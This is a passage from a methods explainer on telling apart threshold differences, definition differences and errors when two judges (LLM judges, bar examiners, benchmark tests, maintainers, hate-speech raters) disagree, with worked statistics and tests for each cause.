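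No human labels are available to distinguish between these explanations. Young judged it infeasible to label all 10,276 cases by hand but suggests labelling a sample. For each disputed case, people would need to decide whether the reasoning refers to the hint and whether it presents the hint as a reason for the answer. If most of the 883 cases refer to the hint without presenting it as a reason, that would confirm the difference in definition. In the 297 metadata cases, the labels would show whether Sonnet had read too much into the text or the pipeline had missed a real reference to the hint.

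### When the rubric leaves a gap

Judges can also apply different definitions while following the same written rules. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from the Thai bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 LLM judges marked the same 15 essay answers out of 10. All received the question, the official grading regulation and a model answer.

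Under the regulation, the mark depends on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. An essay with a correct conclusion gets 0 to 1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. In three essays, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the provision that decides the case in the model answer. The regulation doesn't specify how to classify reasoning that omits the deciding provision.

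The examiners disagreed about what "good reasoning" requires. Examiner A treated the missing citation as decisive and gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2, while Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8. All three agreed that one essay's conclusion was correct, and B noted that the essay included the substance of the missing provision without naming it.

If the pass mark were 5, examiners A and B would disagree only about these three essays out of the 15, and B would pass all of them. A averaged 1.3 on these three, compared with 6.7 for B and 7.2 for C. On the other twelve, A averaged 5.5, not far below B's 6.3 and C's 6.1. The pass/fail split alone could make A look generally severe. A single severity figure for A would combine a small general difference with a large one that appears only when a citation is missing.

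Most of the LLM judges scored the essays roughly as B and C did. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count 22 of the 26 models as close to the majority reading because each averaged at least 5 across the three essays. Sixteen of these averages fell within the 6-to-8 range that B and C used, four were slightly lower and two were higher. Another three models averaged between 4.5 and 4.8. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came close to examiner A, though it gave one essay 5.5.

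Judges can give similar marks while using different definitions. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the three disputed essays between 7.5 and 8, so on those essays alone it seems to agree with B and C. Across all 15 essays, however, its marks had a correlation of −0.21 with B's. According to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, its written justifications describe the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it still gives a high mark because the conclusion is correct.

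The gap in the regulation also affects measures of reliability. Akarajaradwong and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several raters and graded marks. Alpha was 0.77 for the three LLM judges they studied most closely and only 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed essays, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. The LLM judges appeared more reliable almost entirely because they adopted similar readings of a point that the rules leave open, and this agreement is not evidence that their reading is correct.

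People often choose an LLM judge by how well it agrees with a panel of humans. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that on questions like this one, the method favours the majority reading, since a judge that shared A's view would agree less with the panel's average. The study is too small to show how often this happens. The disputed essays all answer one question, and only one examiner holds the minority reading, so it is unclear how many Thai examiners would agree with A. The three examiners also did not meet beforehand to settle how to apply the regulation, although this is realistic for many benchmarks.

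### Automated tests and project maintainers

The difference in definition is clearer in software. Coding benchmarks usually pass a proposed change if the program behaves as automated tests require. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to modify. If tests checked behaviour perfectly, maintainers would reject some changes that passed and accept none that failed, so the disagreement would be one-sided.

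In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, took the changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in public code. The pass rate on the benchmark's tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. Part of that gap reflects how selective or inconsistent the reviewers were. When they reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. After adjusting for this, METR puts the gap at 24.2 points.

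The maintainers' broader definition of acceptable work explains only some of the rejections. They turned down some changes for poor code quality, which the tests don't measure. They turned down others because the change failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests are meant to catch, so part of the gap comes from test errors.

The study's design also makes the disagreement look one-sided. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, and checked this on only 31 such changes, covering 27 problems. Maintainers found a valid change for one of the 27 problems (3.7%). The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 18%, so the tests could be rejecting very few good changes or a substantial number.

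OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) provides evidence that tests do reject good work. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the audited problems, so at least about 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed.

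The engineers found two main kinds of flaw. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other faults that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

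These results don't contradict METR's 3.7%. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, where faulty tests should be most common. It also asked whether the tests could reject a solution that works, while METR asked whether maintainers would accept a particular change. If the tests rejected a working solution with messy code, OpenAI would count the rejection as wrong, but METR would not.

Tests can err in both directions within the same benchmark. After its first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct solutions, and others have tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks,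 while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the figure at 4.1%.

Another approach is to make the automated judge measure what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Tests check most of the behaviour, while an LLM reviews qualities such as readability. Another LLM can adapt the tests to the solution before they run, so that solutions aren't rejected over details like a function's name.

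One task shows how a solution can behave correctly and still fail. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text either way, so the solution would pass a test of the output. But it fails a blocker because a later change to the function could affect only the first line of the warning.

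*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, makes the definition stricter. Its tasks have 43% more blockers, and it puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a programmer should infer without being told. If the instructions describe a fault in one part of the code and the same fault exists in a related part, a thorough solution fixes both. OpenAI counted something similar as a flaw in SWE-bench Verified, where tests required fixes that the description didn't mention. The difference is whether a competent programmer could have inferred the extra requirement from the code, and reviewers can reasonably disagree about that.

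If Cognition had only added blockers to the existing tasks, solutions that passed under the old rubric could fail under the new one, but not the reverse. Scores fell by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. SWE-2 went from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition compares. But the tasks also changed, and the new reference solutions alter 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average. The lower scores could come from harder tasks, a stricter rubric or both, and separating the two effects would require grading the same solutions under both rubrics.

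## How to tell a threshold difference from a difference in definition

A low threshold and a broad definition can produce the same two-by-two table. Suppose two judges mark 1,000 answers yes or no, where yes means the answer passes. Judge A passes 621 answers and judge B passes 379 of those and no others, so cell b is 242 and cell c is zero. These counts come from the earlier example, in which both judges saw the same evidence and A required less of it. But they also fit two judges with different rules. If 621 answers are correct and 379 of those cite a source, A may be passing every correct answer while B passes only the correct answers that cite a source, and neither judge makes a mistake under its own rule.

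Every statistic calculated from the four counts is the same in both cases. Reference labels can't show which case applies, because whoever made the labels also used a definition. If the labels record only whether an answer is correct, B looks severe, with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 100%. If the labels also require a source, B agrees with every label and A looks lenient, with a specificity of 61%.

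Each judge can be modeled as ranking the items from weakest to strongest and answering yes above a cutoff. Judges that differ only in threshold share a ranking but use different cutoffs. Judges with different definitions rank the items differently, and the differences depend on some feature of the items, such as whether an answer cites a source. Random errors also make the rankings differ, but without such a pattern.

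If B's extra requirement is only more of the same evidence, however, the two descriptions are equivalent and no test can choose between them.

### Matching the judges' yes rates

If both judges give graded scores, we can adjust their cut-offs until they return positive verdicts equally often. This makes cells b and c equal, which removes the one-sided surplus and leaves only the disagreement that runs in both directions. If the judges differ only in threshold and use the same evidence, no disagreement remains.

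The table shows what happens in three versions of the example when we make A stricter until it passes 379 answers, the same number as B. In the last row, A's score measures how clearly correct an answer is, which is unrelated to whether the answer cites a source.

| Cause of the disagreement | Disputed before matching | Disputed after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds, same evidence | 242 | 0 |
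| Different thresholds, independent evidence | 334 | 276 |
| Different definitions | 242 | 296 |

A result near zero is good evidence that the judges rank these items the same way. A large remainder is harder to interpret, because independent evidence and different definitions leave remainders of similar size. Running each judge twice on the same items helps to tell these two causes apart. If the judges' evidence differs only because their verdicts vary from run to run, each judge will disagree with its own rerun about as often as it disagrees with the other judge. In the example with different definitions, each judge would agree perfectly with its own rerun.

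Reruns can't detect mistakes that a judge repeats every time. If A always misreads long tables, its reruns will match one another and still differ from B's verdicts, so we also need to examine the items on which the judges still disagree. In the example with different definitions, after matching, only A passes 148 answers, and none of them cites a source. Sorting the answers by whether they cite a source would reveal the cause, but an analyst who hadn't recorded that feature might mistake the disagreement for noise.

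Matching can also hide a difference in definition. If the answers that cite sources are usually the most clearly correct ones, raising A's cut-off will select mostly the same answers as B's rule. The two may select different answers on another set, where those that cite sources aren't usually the most clearly correct.

The graded scores may come from a rating scale, from the probability that a model assigns to "yes", or from the share of yes verdicts over repeated runs. A rating scale can offer fewer usable cut-off points than it appears to. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine LLMs rate social media comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus on ten questions. Most questions have five possible answers, ranging, for example, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the estimated steps between neighbouring answers were out of order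 for the LLMs. This usually means that some middle answers are never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment is. The scale then works more like a yes-or-no question, and moving the cut-off by one mark may change very little. High agreement between LLMs doesn't guarantee a usable scale, since their answers agreed well on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76).

Two judges' scores can be highly correlated and still leave a good deal of disagreement that thresholds can't explain. In the same study, Sachdeva and Boudol scored 5,990 comments for hatefulness twice, once from the human ratings and once from the LLM ratings, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve and each is cut at its own median, about one comment in eight would still fall above one median and below the other.

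### Comparing different kinds of item

A judge with a lower threshold should answer yes at least as often as the other judge on every kind of item, apart from chance variation. If the direction of the disagreement reverses on some kind of item, a single difference in threshold can't be the whole explanation. Such a reversal occurred on Young's metadata hints.

Sachdeva and Boudol looked for such patterns by adding a term to the Rasch equation for each LLM-question pair. The term measures how much the LLM's severity on that question differs from its overall severity. If an LLM differs from people only by a general threshold, its terms for all ten questions should be close to zero.

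In their study, "yes" means that a comment shows an aspect of hatefulness, and "severe" means slow to flag a comment. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human rater, so they flagged comments more readily. The gap varied considerably. GPT-OSS 120B was about 0.6 logits less severe than GPT-5.4, which multiplies the odds of choosing the more hateful answer by about 1.8. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

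A general threshold didn't explain everything, because 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero, when chance would produce only four or five at the usual 5% level. All nine LLMs applied the label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, and they were generally less ready than predicted to flag dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

These terms measure departures from each LLM's own average, so a strongly negative term on one question tends to make the terms on other questions positive. This makes them easy to misread as reversals. An LLM with a positive term for genocide might still flag genocide more readily than people do, but by a smaller margin than on other questions. Establishing a reversal requires adding the term to the overall severity or comparing the ratings directly.

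Sachdeva and Boudol directly compare human and LLM ratings of two comments. One is a profane demand that an immigrant learn the country's language. About 65% of the human raters considered it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the LLMs. The other is about violence against disabled people. Roughly 88% of both groups considered it violent, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the LLMs considered it genocidal. The LLMs flagged these comments less readily than people did, although they flagged more readily overall. Sachdeva and Boudol chose the comments from among the largest disagreements, so they show that such reversals occur but not how often.

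Sachdeva and Boudol propose that the LLMs read the severe questions literally but apply "hate speech" to any comment with negative language near a targeted group. The genocide question does specify "the deliberate killing of a large group of people", which many violent comments don't call for. They suspect that safety training causes the broad use of "hate speech", but did not test this.

The departures are between questions, so they could also arise if an LLM shared people's understanding of both terms but set a low threshold for hate speech and a high one for genocide. Comparing different kinds of comment on the *same* questions gives a stronger test. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for the group that each comment targets in the set of 5,990 comments. Of 126 such terms, 82 were significant. All nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted,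 and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. The LLMs evidently respond to something in the comments besides the hatefulness that the human scale measures. The difference could also lie partly in the human ratings, which provide the standard for every group.

The order of the questions also affected the LLMs. When Sachdeva and Boudol put the genocide question first and the sentiment question last, four of the nine became significantly less likely to flag, and their odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.8. A comparison of judges therefore needs to keep the question order the same, because otherwise a judge may seem more severe partly because of the order.

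Noise can also cause a reversal. When two kinds of item have very different base rates, the noisier of two even-handed judges can look lenient on one kind and strict on the other. It is safer to compare kinds of item with similar base rates, or to compare the judges on true positives and true negatives separately. An analyst who checks many kinds of item should also expect a few reversals by chance, and should confirm the interesting ones on items not used to find them.

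Disagreement that consistently runs in one direction is weak evidence for a difference in threshold. It also occurs when one definition contains the other, because the judge with the broader definition then says yes at least as often on every group of items. The types of items in dispute are a more useful clue. If the thresholds differ, the disputed items are borderline cases of every kind, and the judges agree once the evidence is strong enough. If one definition contains the other, the disputed items share the feature that only the broader definition covers, and they include obvious examples of it.

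### Changing the rubric

The first two tests rely on existing differences between the items. A more direct test is to change the judges' instructions and see how their disagreement changes. If the judges differ in threshold, asking the more lenient one to be stricter should remove most of the disagreement. If they differ over a particular rule, adding that rule to both sets of instructions should settle the disagreements about it and leave the others largely unchanged.

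Weng and colleagues measured how strongly LLM judges respond to changes in strictness. The judges read records of AI agents at work and decided whether each agent had complied with a safety policy. Each judge assessed 200 records under a strict and a lenient version of the policy. To measure the effect of wording alone, the researchers also rewrote a standard policy in three ways, changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms and moving exceptions to the front. Three people confirmed that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning. The researchers also ran the original prompt three times to measure how often verdicts change when the prompt stays the same, and subtracted that rate from the effect of rewriting.

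| Judge | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Changes from unsafe to safe | Verdicts changed by equivalent rewriting, beyond run-to-run variation | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 of 141 | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 of 123 | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 118 of 118 | −0.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 of 70 | 7.6% | 1.1% |
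| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 of 64 | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Across the five judges, 515 of the 516 changes went in the expected direction. So the same model given two sets of instructions can produce a disagreement as one-sided as Young's split of 883 to 2.

Weng and colleagues' results show that judges respond more strongly to real changes in policy than to meaningless rewriting. They don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to both with "comparable strength". After subtracting run-to-run variation from both effects, the change from strict to lenient had about 4 times the effect of equivalent rewriting for Gemini 3 Flash and about 50 times for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.6-sol showed no effect of rewriting. The largest effect of any single type of rewrite was 10.4%, for changes of sentence structure with Gemini 3 Flash. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 9.1%, which is the figure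 for DeepSeek-V3.2 when exceptions moved to the front. The effects of policy changes and rewriting are close only if one counts every malformed reply from Gemini as a changed verdict, which raises its average for equivalent rewriting to 26.6%.

The exact ratios mean little because they depend on how far apart the strict and lenient policies are. The main sample from this benchmark also overrepresents ambiguous records, which people had labelled differently under strict and lenient standards. These make up half the sample but only about 10% of the full benchmark, so changes in strictness would probably affect fewer verdicts on typical records.

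A narrower version of the conclusion does hold. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning should have had no effect, but it clearly affected three of the five judges. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a review date, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Anyone who changes a rubric to find the cause of a disagreement therefore also needs to test a reworded rubric with the same meaning, as a control. If adding a rule about sources settles 5% of the disputes and rewording alone settles 4%, the rule explains very little of the disagreement.

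Weng and colleagues also count "unreasonable changes", which are verdict changes on unambiguous records after equivalent rewriting. These made up 31% of all changes for GPT-5.6-sol. But that judge changed its verdicts no more often after rewriting than when it was given the identical prompt again, so its unreasonable changes are probably run-to-run variation rather than a reaction to the wording.

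It is also hard to change strictness without changing the definition. Weng and colleagues describe their two policies as covering the same risks with different thresholds. Under the strict policy, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user has authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it is unsafe if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient "or that the disclosure causes significant harm". The strict policy has no such harm condition, so an agent that sends data to an authorised recipient and causes significant harm complies with the strict policy but breaks the lenient one. Such records must have been rare, as only one verdict changed from safe to unsafe. Changes in a single direction therefore don't prove that only the threshold changed, even when the researchers intended to change nothing else.

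### Whether a stricter instruction costs ability

A stricter instruction might also change how well a judge separates good work from bad. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "judge datasheet", a set of standard measurements for LLM judges. Dark current is the small current a light sensor produces even in complete darkness. The equivalent in a judge is a preference between two answers that are identical or blank.

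The researchers built answers to ten tasks with five required elements each, so that one answer in a pair could be better by a known number of elements. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the better answer or declare a tie. They then gave one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, a stricter instruction to declare a tie when answers differed only in wording or style.

| Difference between the answers | Names a winner or picks the better answer, original instruction | Same, stricter instruction |
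|---|---|---|
| None | 31 of 120 (any winner is wrong) | 0 of 120 |
| One element | 94 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Five elements | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The stricter instruction removed all the false preferences, but the judge then missed half of the smallest real differences, each time declaring a tie rather than picking the worse answer. The first version of the paper concluded that prompting changes a judge's threshold but not its ability to detect differences.

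The revised version withdraws that conclusion, and a rough calculation shows why there are too few data to support it. If we treat naming a winner as a yes and a one-element difference as a true positive, the judge's d′ is 2.2 with the original instruction. With the stricter one, the observed false-alarm rate is zero, and the usual correction gives a d′ of about 2.6. But the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.1%, the top of the 95% interval, which would make d′ about 1.9, so the judge's ability may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. To find out which, we would need to test several levels of strictness, enough to trace a curve, and many more pairs of equal quality.

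In a later experiment on pairs from a public benchmark, Usami and colleagues found signs that a stricter instruction changed how much the order of the answers mattered, so they are cautious about explanations that involve only the criterion. Anyone who changes a judge's instructions should measure both kinds of error again, since a lower yes rate doesn't show which of the two properties has changed.

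Showing each pair in both orders also separates a real preference from an effect of the order. Qwen2.5-14B named a winner in 99% of its comparisons between equally good answers. In 27 of the 60 pairs it chose the same answer both times, so it was responding to something in the text, such as the phrasing. This suggests that the judge applies a criterion the task doesn't include, which is a difference in definition. In 32 pairs it chose the same position both times, switching answers when the order changed, which is an error under any definition.

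### Comparing what the judges perceive

Two judges can also disagree because they detect different qualities in an item, or because they detect the same qualities but weight them differently. We can find out which by having each judge assess the separate qualities as well as give an overall verdict.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, did this on a large scale. They asked 21 LLM judges which response was better in 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources. They also asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail, and counted a judge's answer about an attribute only if it stayed the same when the responses swapped places.

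The judges often agreed on the attributes even when they preferred different responses. Cao and colleagues set aside two judges that were strongly affected by the order of the responses. Among the rest, agreement on attributes was 91.9% when two judges chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different ones. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which home-workout plan was better. All 19 considered one plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent reading considered the other more insightful. Seven people who compared a small set of difficult pairs also agreed more on the attributes (92.8%) than on the winner (57.6%).

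An average over 87 attributes can make LLM judges' perceptions look more alike than they are on the attributes that decide the verdict. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66% of the time. They agreed over 90% of the time on attributes such as detail and verbosity, which are easier to see and usually matter less to the choice.

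Cao and colleagues then selected the cases in which two judges both had consistent readings on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, about two-thirds of the 21.8% rate when their readings conflicted on at least one attribute.

Different priorities may not explain all of the 14.5%. Agreement on 20 attributes leaves up to 67 on which at least one judge had no consistent reading. When Cao and colleagues required 30 shared readings, disagreement on the winner fell to 10.9%, and with 40 to 7.5%. Part of this fall may come from a change in the sample, because pairs that differ clearly in 40 ways probably have a more obvious winner. The judges may also have agreed on which response was clearer but not on how much clearer, and some disagreement is noise. One very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, disagreed with the others in 35.8%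 of its conflict-free cases. Without it and the next smallest model, the average falls from 14.5% to about 12%.

Better evidence for different priorities comes from a model that predicts each judge's choice from its attribute readings:

P(judge chooses the first response) = σ(β + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here each d records which response has more of an attribute, each w is that attribute's weight in the judge's choices, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights from separate halves of the data and found them stable, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99. The correlation between different judges' weights averaged only 0.61. Using one set of attribute readings for all the judges gave 0.58, so the weights don't differ only because of differences in those readings.

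The study concerns choices between two responses, but its model might also be used to test judges that pass or fail single items. Each d would then record whether an item has a quality, such as being correct or citing a source. A lower threshold would appear as a higher constant β with the same weights. A different definition would appear as different weights. For example, a judge that ignores sources would give them a weight of about zero. Judges that perceive an item differently would have different d values, before any weights are applied.

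Noisy verdicts shrink all of a judge's weights together, so the comparison should use their relative sizes. If judge B's weights are all half the size of judge A's, B is probably less consistent rather than using a different definition. A missing attribute is a more serious problem. If nobody asks the judges whether an answer cites a source, a judge that requires sources may appear to have a low constant, and a difference in definition will look like a difference in threshold.

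A rubric lists the qualities a judge should consider, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will give them the intended weight. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao and colleagues gave four judges a rubric with the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels. Agreement with the labels rose for all four, but Qwen3.5-4B's weights moved slightly further from those that fit the labels best.

### Asking people about the disputed items

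The most direct test is for people to examine a random sample of the disputed items without knowing which judge said yes. The sample has to include both the items that only judge A marked yes (cell b) and the items that only judge B marked yes, because people who found that A was usually right about the first group would learn nothing about the second. If either group is very small, they can examine all of it.

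Asking a person which judge is right wastes much of the effort, because the answer depends on that person's definition. The three Thai bar examiners, for example, would have given different answers about the essays that omitted the deciding provision. It is more informative to ask about each part of the definition separately, including how strong the evidence for it is. For the apples, the questions could be whether there is a bruise, how large it is, and whether there are insect marks.

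The answers would point to different causes:

- If most of the disputed apples have small bruises, the inspectors probably differ in threshold.
- If most have conspicuous insect marks and no bruise, they probably differ in definition.
- If many have no damage of any kind, or a large bruise that one inspector missed, at least one inspector is making mistakes.

More than one cause may be present, and the sample shows roughly how much each contributes. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen items from cell b have insect marks and no bruise, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of such items in the whole cell is 71% to 87%. The results for the two cells should stay separate, because a combined figure would depend on how many items came from each.

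Blinding matters because reviewers who see a judge's verdict and explanation may be persuaded by them. Mixing in items on which the judges agreed also helps, because reviewers who know that every item is disputed may start to see borderline cases everywhere. The agreed items also provide a baseline. If reviewers call 60% of the disputed items borderline, that supports a threshold explanation only when they call a smaller share of the agreed items borderline.

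The random sample is as important as the blinding. The two comments that Sachdeva and Boudol describe illustrate how LLMs and people read a question differently, but a sample of the most extreme disagreements will contain few borderline cases, so it would tend to suggest a difference in definition whatever the main cause. Using another LLM to review the disputed items is cheaper, but that LLM has its own threshold and definition, so its verdicts need checking in the same way.

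### When a lenient judge should pass everything a strict one passes

Economists face a version of this problem when they use court records to study how pretrial release affects defendants. They compare defendants who were randomly assigned to lenient and strict judges. The method usually assumes *monotonicity*, meaning that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would release. If yes means release in the two-by-two table, cell c must be empty under this assumption.

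Each defendant normally appears before only one of the judges, so nobody can count cell c directly. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, devised an indirect test. Suppose one judge releases 50% of defendants and another releases 52%. If monotonicity holds, the second judge would release everyone the first would, plus another 2% of defendants. The share of defendants who are later rearrested can differ by at most 2 percentage points between the judges, apart from chance. If it differs by 5 points, either the second judge would detain some people the first would release, or one of the method's other assumptions is false. By the same reasoning, judges with equal release rates should have equal rearrest rates, apart from chance. Comparing such judges is the economists' counterpart to matching two automated judges' yes rates.

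Strict monotonicity fails if even one defendant would be released only by the stricter of two judges. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie therefore also propose a weaker condition, which allows exceptions as long as the judges who would release a given defendant are on average more lenient than those who would not.

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) applied similar reasoning to radiologists' diagnoses of pneumonia from chest X-rays. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If they had been as skilled as the others and differed only in threshold, they would have missed fewer cases or the same number, so the radiologists must also have differed in skill.

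In their model, the two differences are connected because radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones set a lower threshold. An LLM judge might similarly be lenient if its instructions or training penalize failing good work more than passing bad work. Making such a judge stricter would then only replace some wrong passes with wrong failures.

LLM judges are easier to study than courts and hospitals because any number of them can mark the same items, which makes cell c observable. If cell c is clearly larger than run-to-run variation would produce, the judges do not differ only in the threshold they apply to shared evidence. An empty cell c is less informative, because different thresholds and nested definitions both satisfy monotonicity.

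### What each cause predicts

The table shows the result to expect from each test if the disagreement has only one cause. "Errors" covers random noise and differences in ability between judges that share a definition.

| Test | Different thresholds | Different definitions | Errors | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the yes rates | Little disagreement remains | Disagreement remains and follows a feature of the items | Disagreement remains; if it is random, each judge's reruns vary as much | Related qualities can hide a difference in definition |
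| Compare kinds of item | Same direction throughout; disputed items are borderline | Direction may reverse, or disputes cluster on one kind of item and include clear cases | Direction may reverse where base rates differ | Chance reversals when there are many comparisons |
| Make one judge's instructions stricter or more lenient | Most disputes disappear | Yes rates may match, but disputes remain in both directions | Yes rates may match, but scattered disputes remain | The new wording may also change the definition |
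| Add a rule on the disputed point | Little change | Disputes about that point shrink | Little change | Judges may ignore the rule or react to irrelevant wording |
| Compare attribute readings | Same readings and relative weights, different constant | Same readings, different relative weights | Different readings, or weights that are all smaller | Attributes that nobody measured |
| Review both disputed cells blind | Mostly weak evidence of a shared property | Clear cases whose verdict depends on the rule | One judge is wrong under either rule | Reviewers bring their own definition |
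| Count the smaller cell | Empty if the evidence is the same | Empty if the definitions are nested | Usually not empty | An empty cell fits two different causes |

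## Estimating error rates without a trusted reference

When a judge passes an answer that the answer key rejects, the key may be wrong, though the judge is usually assumed to be lenient. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. The key wrongly rejects 10% of the right answers, perhaps because they take an unexpected form, and accepts no wrong ones. A judge that makes no mistakes will pass 95 answers that the key rejects and fail none that the key accepts. It fails only 50 of the 145 answers the key rejects, so its specificity appears to be 34%. If the model had got only 500 answers right, the same judge and key would give a specificity of 91%. A key with this kind of error therefore understates the judge's specificity more as the models being tested improve.

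Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, describe the same effect in medicine. If a standard test misses some cases and researchers assume it misses none, they will overestimate the false positive rate of a new test. Hui and Walter's examples include computer diagnosis, which looks worse than it is when researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct.

Hard questions make errors in the answer key more likely. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems from physicists and compared AI agents' final answers with the physicists' own solutions. They initially marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved. After consulting the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution matched Astra's answer. A judge that had accepted those answers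 from the start would have looked lenient against the original key. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Two prompts also left a convention open, so Chandra and colleagues widened the key to accept the agents' choices.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that an LLM and a person may label a text differently because the coding rule allows both readings, in which case neither label is wrong. They had 13 LLMs and three people label texts from 14 political science studies, using the same written rules. Recent LLMs agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with one another. Clarifying a vague rule increased agreement both among the people and between people and LLMs. The three people were the authors, so the result may not hold for other coders, but it gives little reason to assume that the human label is correct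 when the two differ.

### Why checking only the disputed items is not enough

According to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 review, statisticians typically advise against correcting the reference by asking an expert to check every item on which it disagrees with the judge, because this gives biased estimates. Medical researchers call this method discrepant or discrepancy analysis.

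The bias comes from items on which the judge and the reference make the same mistake. Nobody checks those items, so they count as successes for the judge. The table shows 1,000 items, half of them positive. The judge and the reference each misjudge 10% of the items in each class, and the expert is always right.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which both are wrong | 10 | 80 |
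| Disputed items | 180 | 40 |
| Judge's true accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy against the original reference | 82% | 96% |
| Accuracy after the expert checks the disputed items | 91% | 98% |

The check can never lower the estimate, because every disputed item already counts as an error by the judge. It brings the estimate close to the true error rate when errors are independent, but when errors are shared, the estimate is already too high and the check raises it further.

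Chandra and colleagues describe re-examining only the answers they had marked wrong, so those corrections could only raise an agent's score. The bias is probably small in their case, because the answers are hard to guess and an agent would have to repeat the physicist's mistake to match a faulty solution. But with yes-or-no labels, any two mistakes about the same item match.

Checking a random sample of the agreed items as well would reveal the problem. In the example with shared errors, 80 of the 960 agreed items are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about eight errors. Labelling only the disputed items is still enough to compare two judges.

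### How latent class models work

Latent class models estimate error rates without any reference. They treat the true label as unobserved and infer each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among several judges. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) develops the best-known version, for errors in patient records.

The model assumes that every item belongs to one of two classes, positive or negative, and that each judge has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. It also assumes that the judges err independently given the truth. With base rate π and three judges, the share of items on which A and B say yes and C says no is then

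π · Se(A) · Se(B) · [1 − Se(C)] + (1 − π) · [1 − Sp(A)] · [1 − Sp(B)] · Sp(C)

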